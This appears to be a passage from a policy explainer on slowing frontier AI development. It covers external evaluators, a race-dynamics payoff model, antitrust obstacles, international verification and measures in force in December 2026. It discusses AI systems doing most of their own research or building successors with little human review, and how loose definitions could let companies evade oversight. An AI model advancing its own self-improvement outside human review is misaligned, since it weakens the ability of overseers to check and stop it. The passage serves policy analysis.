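Someone outside the company has to verify the measurement, and embedded evaluators could do so if they work fast enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which studied research speed and did not have to approve a particular model, took eleven weeks. A review that long could not keep up with every release.

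Someone also needs the power to act on evaluation results. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Evaluators can warn a company but cannot stop it. Amodei would give an agency that power. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for shared limits, but Parekh notes that their essay includes no government role or means of enforcement.

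Lifting a limit also requires a decision, and in the June halt that decision was the slow part. "A successor to the monitors" is a vague condition, so a company under commercial pressure might say it had met it while its rivals and the evaluators disagreed.

### Why no company can slow the others

A company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this leads companies to move faster than any of them thinks wise, even if all act in good faith. Investors add to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, money committed in the expectation of rapid development.

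In a simple model of the trap, two companies each choose to go fast or slow. If only one goes fast, it gains g and the other loses l. Each company that goes fast also creates a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by d.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 0 | −l − d |
| Go fast | g − d | −2d |

If g and l are both larger than d, going fast is better whatever the rival does. Both companies then end up at −2d, although both would prefer 0. Now suppose they agree to go slow, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and fine it F. Keeping the agreement pays only if

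qF > g − d

If a lead were worth $10 billion to a developer, the danger amounted to an expected loss of $2 billion, and the chance of being caught were one half, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion to deter a violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Better inspection allows a smaller fine, but deterrence still requires both some chance of detection and some penalty.

Amodei disputes that companies are so trapped. He describes a "race to the top" in which customers and recruits reward a company for good safety practices and its rivals copy those practices. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI promised evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI's. But those steps reveal information, and neither requires a company to hold back a model. The theory predicts that rivals will also copy Anthropic's delay. None had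 done so by early December, though Anthropic had announced it only days earlier.

A formal agreement to slow down might break American competition law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Amodei wrote in an essay on 12 September that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By 20 September, both remarks had appeared in a lawsuit. Stan (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

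*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would not obviously cover an agreement to delay models. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A limit set by statute would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with one another.

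Countries face the same problem, but they have no common government to impose a fine. Some Chinese commentators have called the proposal a Cold War tactic. They have grounds for suspicion, because Amodei proposes cooperating with China while keeping the controls on chip exports, and he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would be useful but would not limit AI training in either country.

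Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before, under a 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. AI capability would be harder to check than missiles, which inspectors can count, because there is no agreed way yet to measure it.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, as the White House's science adviser alleges. If Chinese developers depend less on American models, a limit on American companies alone could use up the American lead of four to seven months before it achieved much.

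### Who would gain, and what the words mean

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. Mills reports a related criticism, that safety rules could protect established companies from smaller rivals.

A fixed limit on capability disadvantages the leading company most, because weaker companies can catch up while the leader waits. A rule that slows every company equally keeps them in the same order. Amodei's waiting period is closer to an equal slowdown, and his thresholds are closer to a fixed limit. Exempting companies below the frontier would help small rivals, but only until they neared the frontier themselves.

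Leicht (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, which is that nobody knows what pacing would involve. He warns that if specialists do not work out the details soon, policymakers will adopt a flawed version after some future scare.

Parekh describes recursive self-improvement as a scale. People first do AI research with some help from AI, then supervise while AI does most of it, and finally leave AI to build its own successor. He places frontier AI companies in the middle of that scale. A law against "full" self-improvement would have to say how much human involvement is enough, and a company could satisfy a loose definition by having an employee approve work that nobody had read.

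The waiting period raises a similar difficulty because it forbids using a new model to make future models more capable but allows safety research. Software that makes experiments run faster helps both, so an inspector would have to judge what the company meant to use it for. California's definition of a reportable incident failed within seven months, even though it described events much easier to recognise than intent.

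### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | At work in Anthropic, pilot at OpenAI |
| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed for a law |
| Delay to the next training run | Anthropic only, until January or later |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic only, until it improves its classifiers |
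| Publication of loss data | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Common limits on capability | Proposal, with no agreed number or milestone |
| Government power to block training | Proposal |
| Antitrust waiver for pacing | Proposal |

AI companies' chief executives have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Altman, it commits them to establishing standards and best practices for safety but does not set a speed. Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments. California could enforce these steps only if Anthropic added them to its published safety framework.

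Every other proposal on the list needs a law or an agreement, and a law to slow AI would face the same lag as any other. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. Legislatures that started without a draft have often needed 18 to 26 months after a disaster to pass a law. At that pace, a law responding to the July incident would pass between January and September 2028, but the dangerous swarm that Amodei described in September could exist by some point between March and September 2027. Congress could act faster if it built on the FRONTIER Act, since legislatures with a draft ready have taken three to twelve months. But that bill contains no waiting period or capability thresholds, so Congress would still have to write the provisions that slow development.
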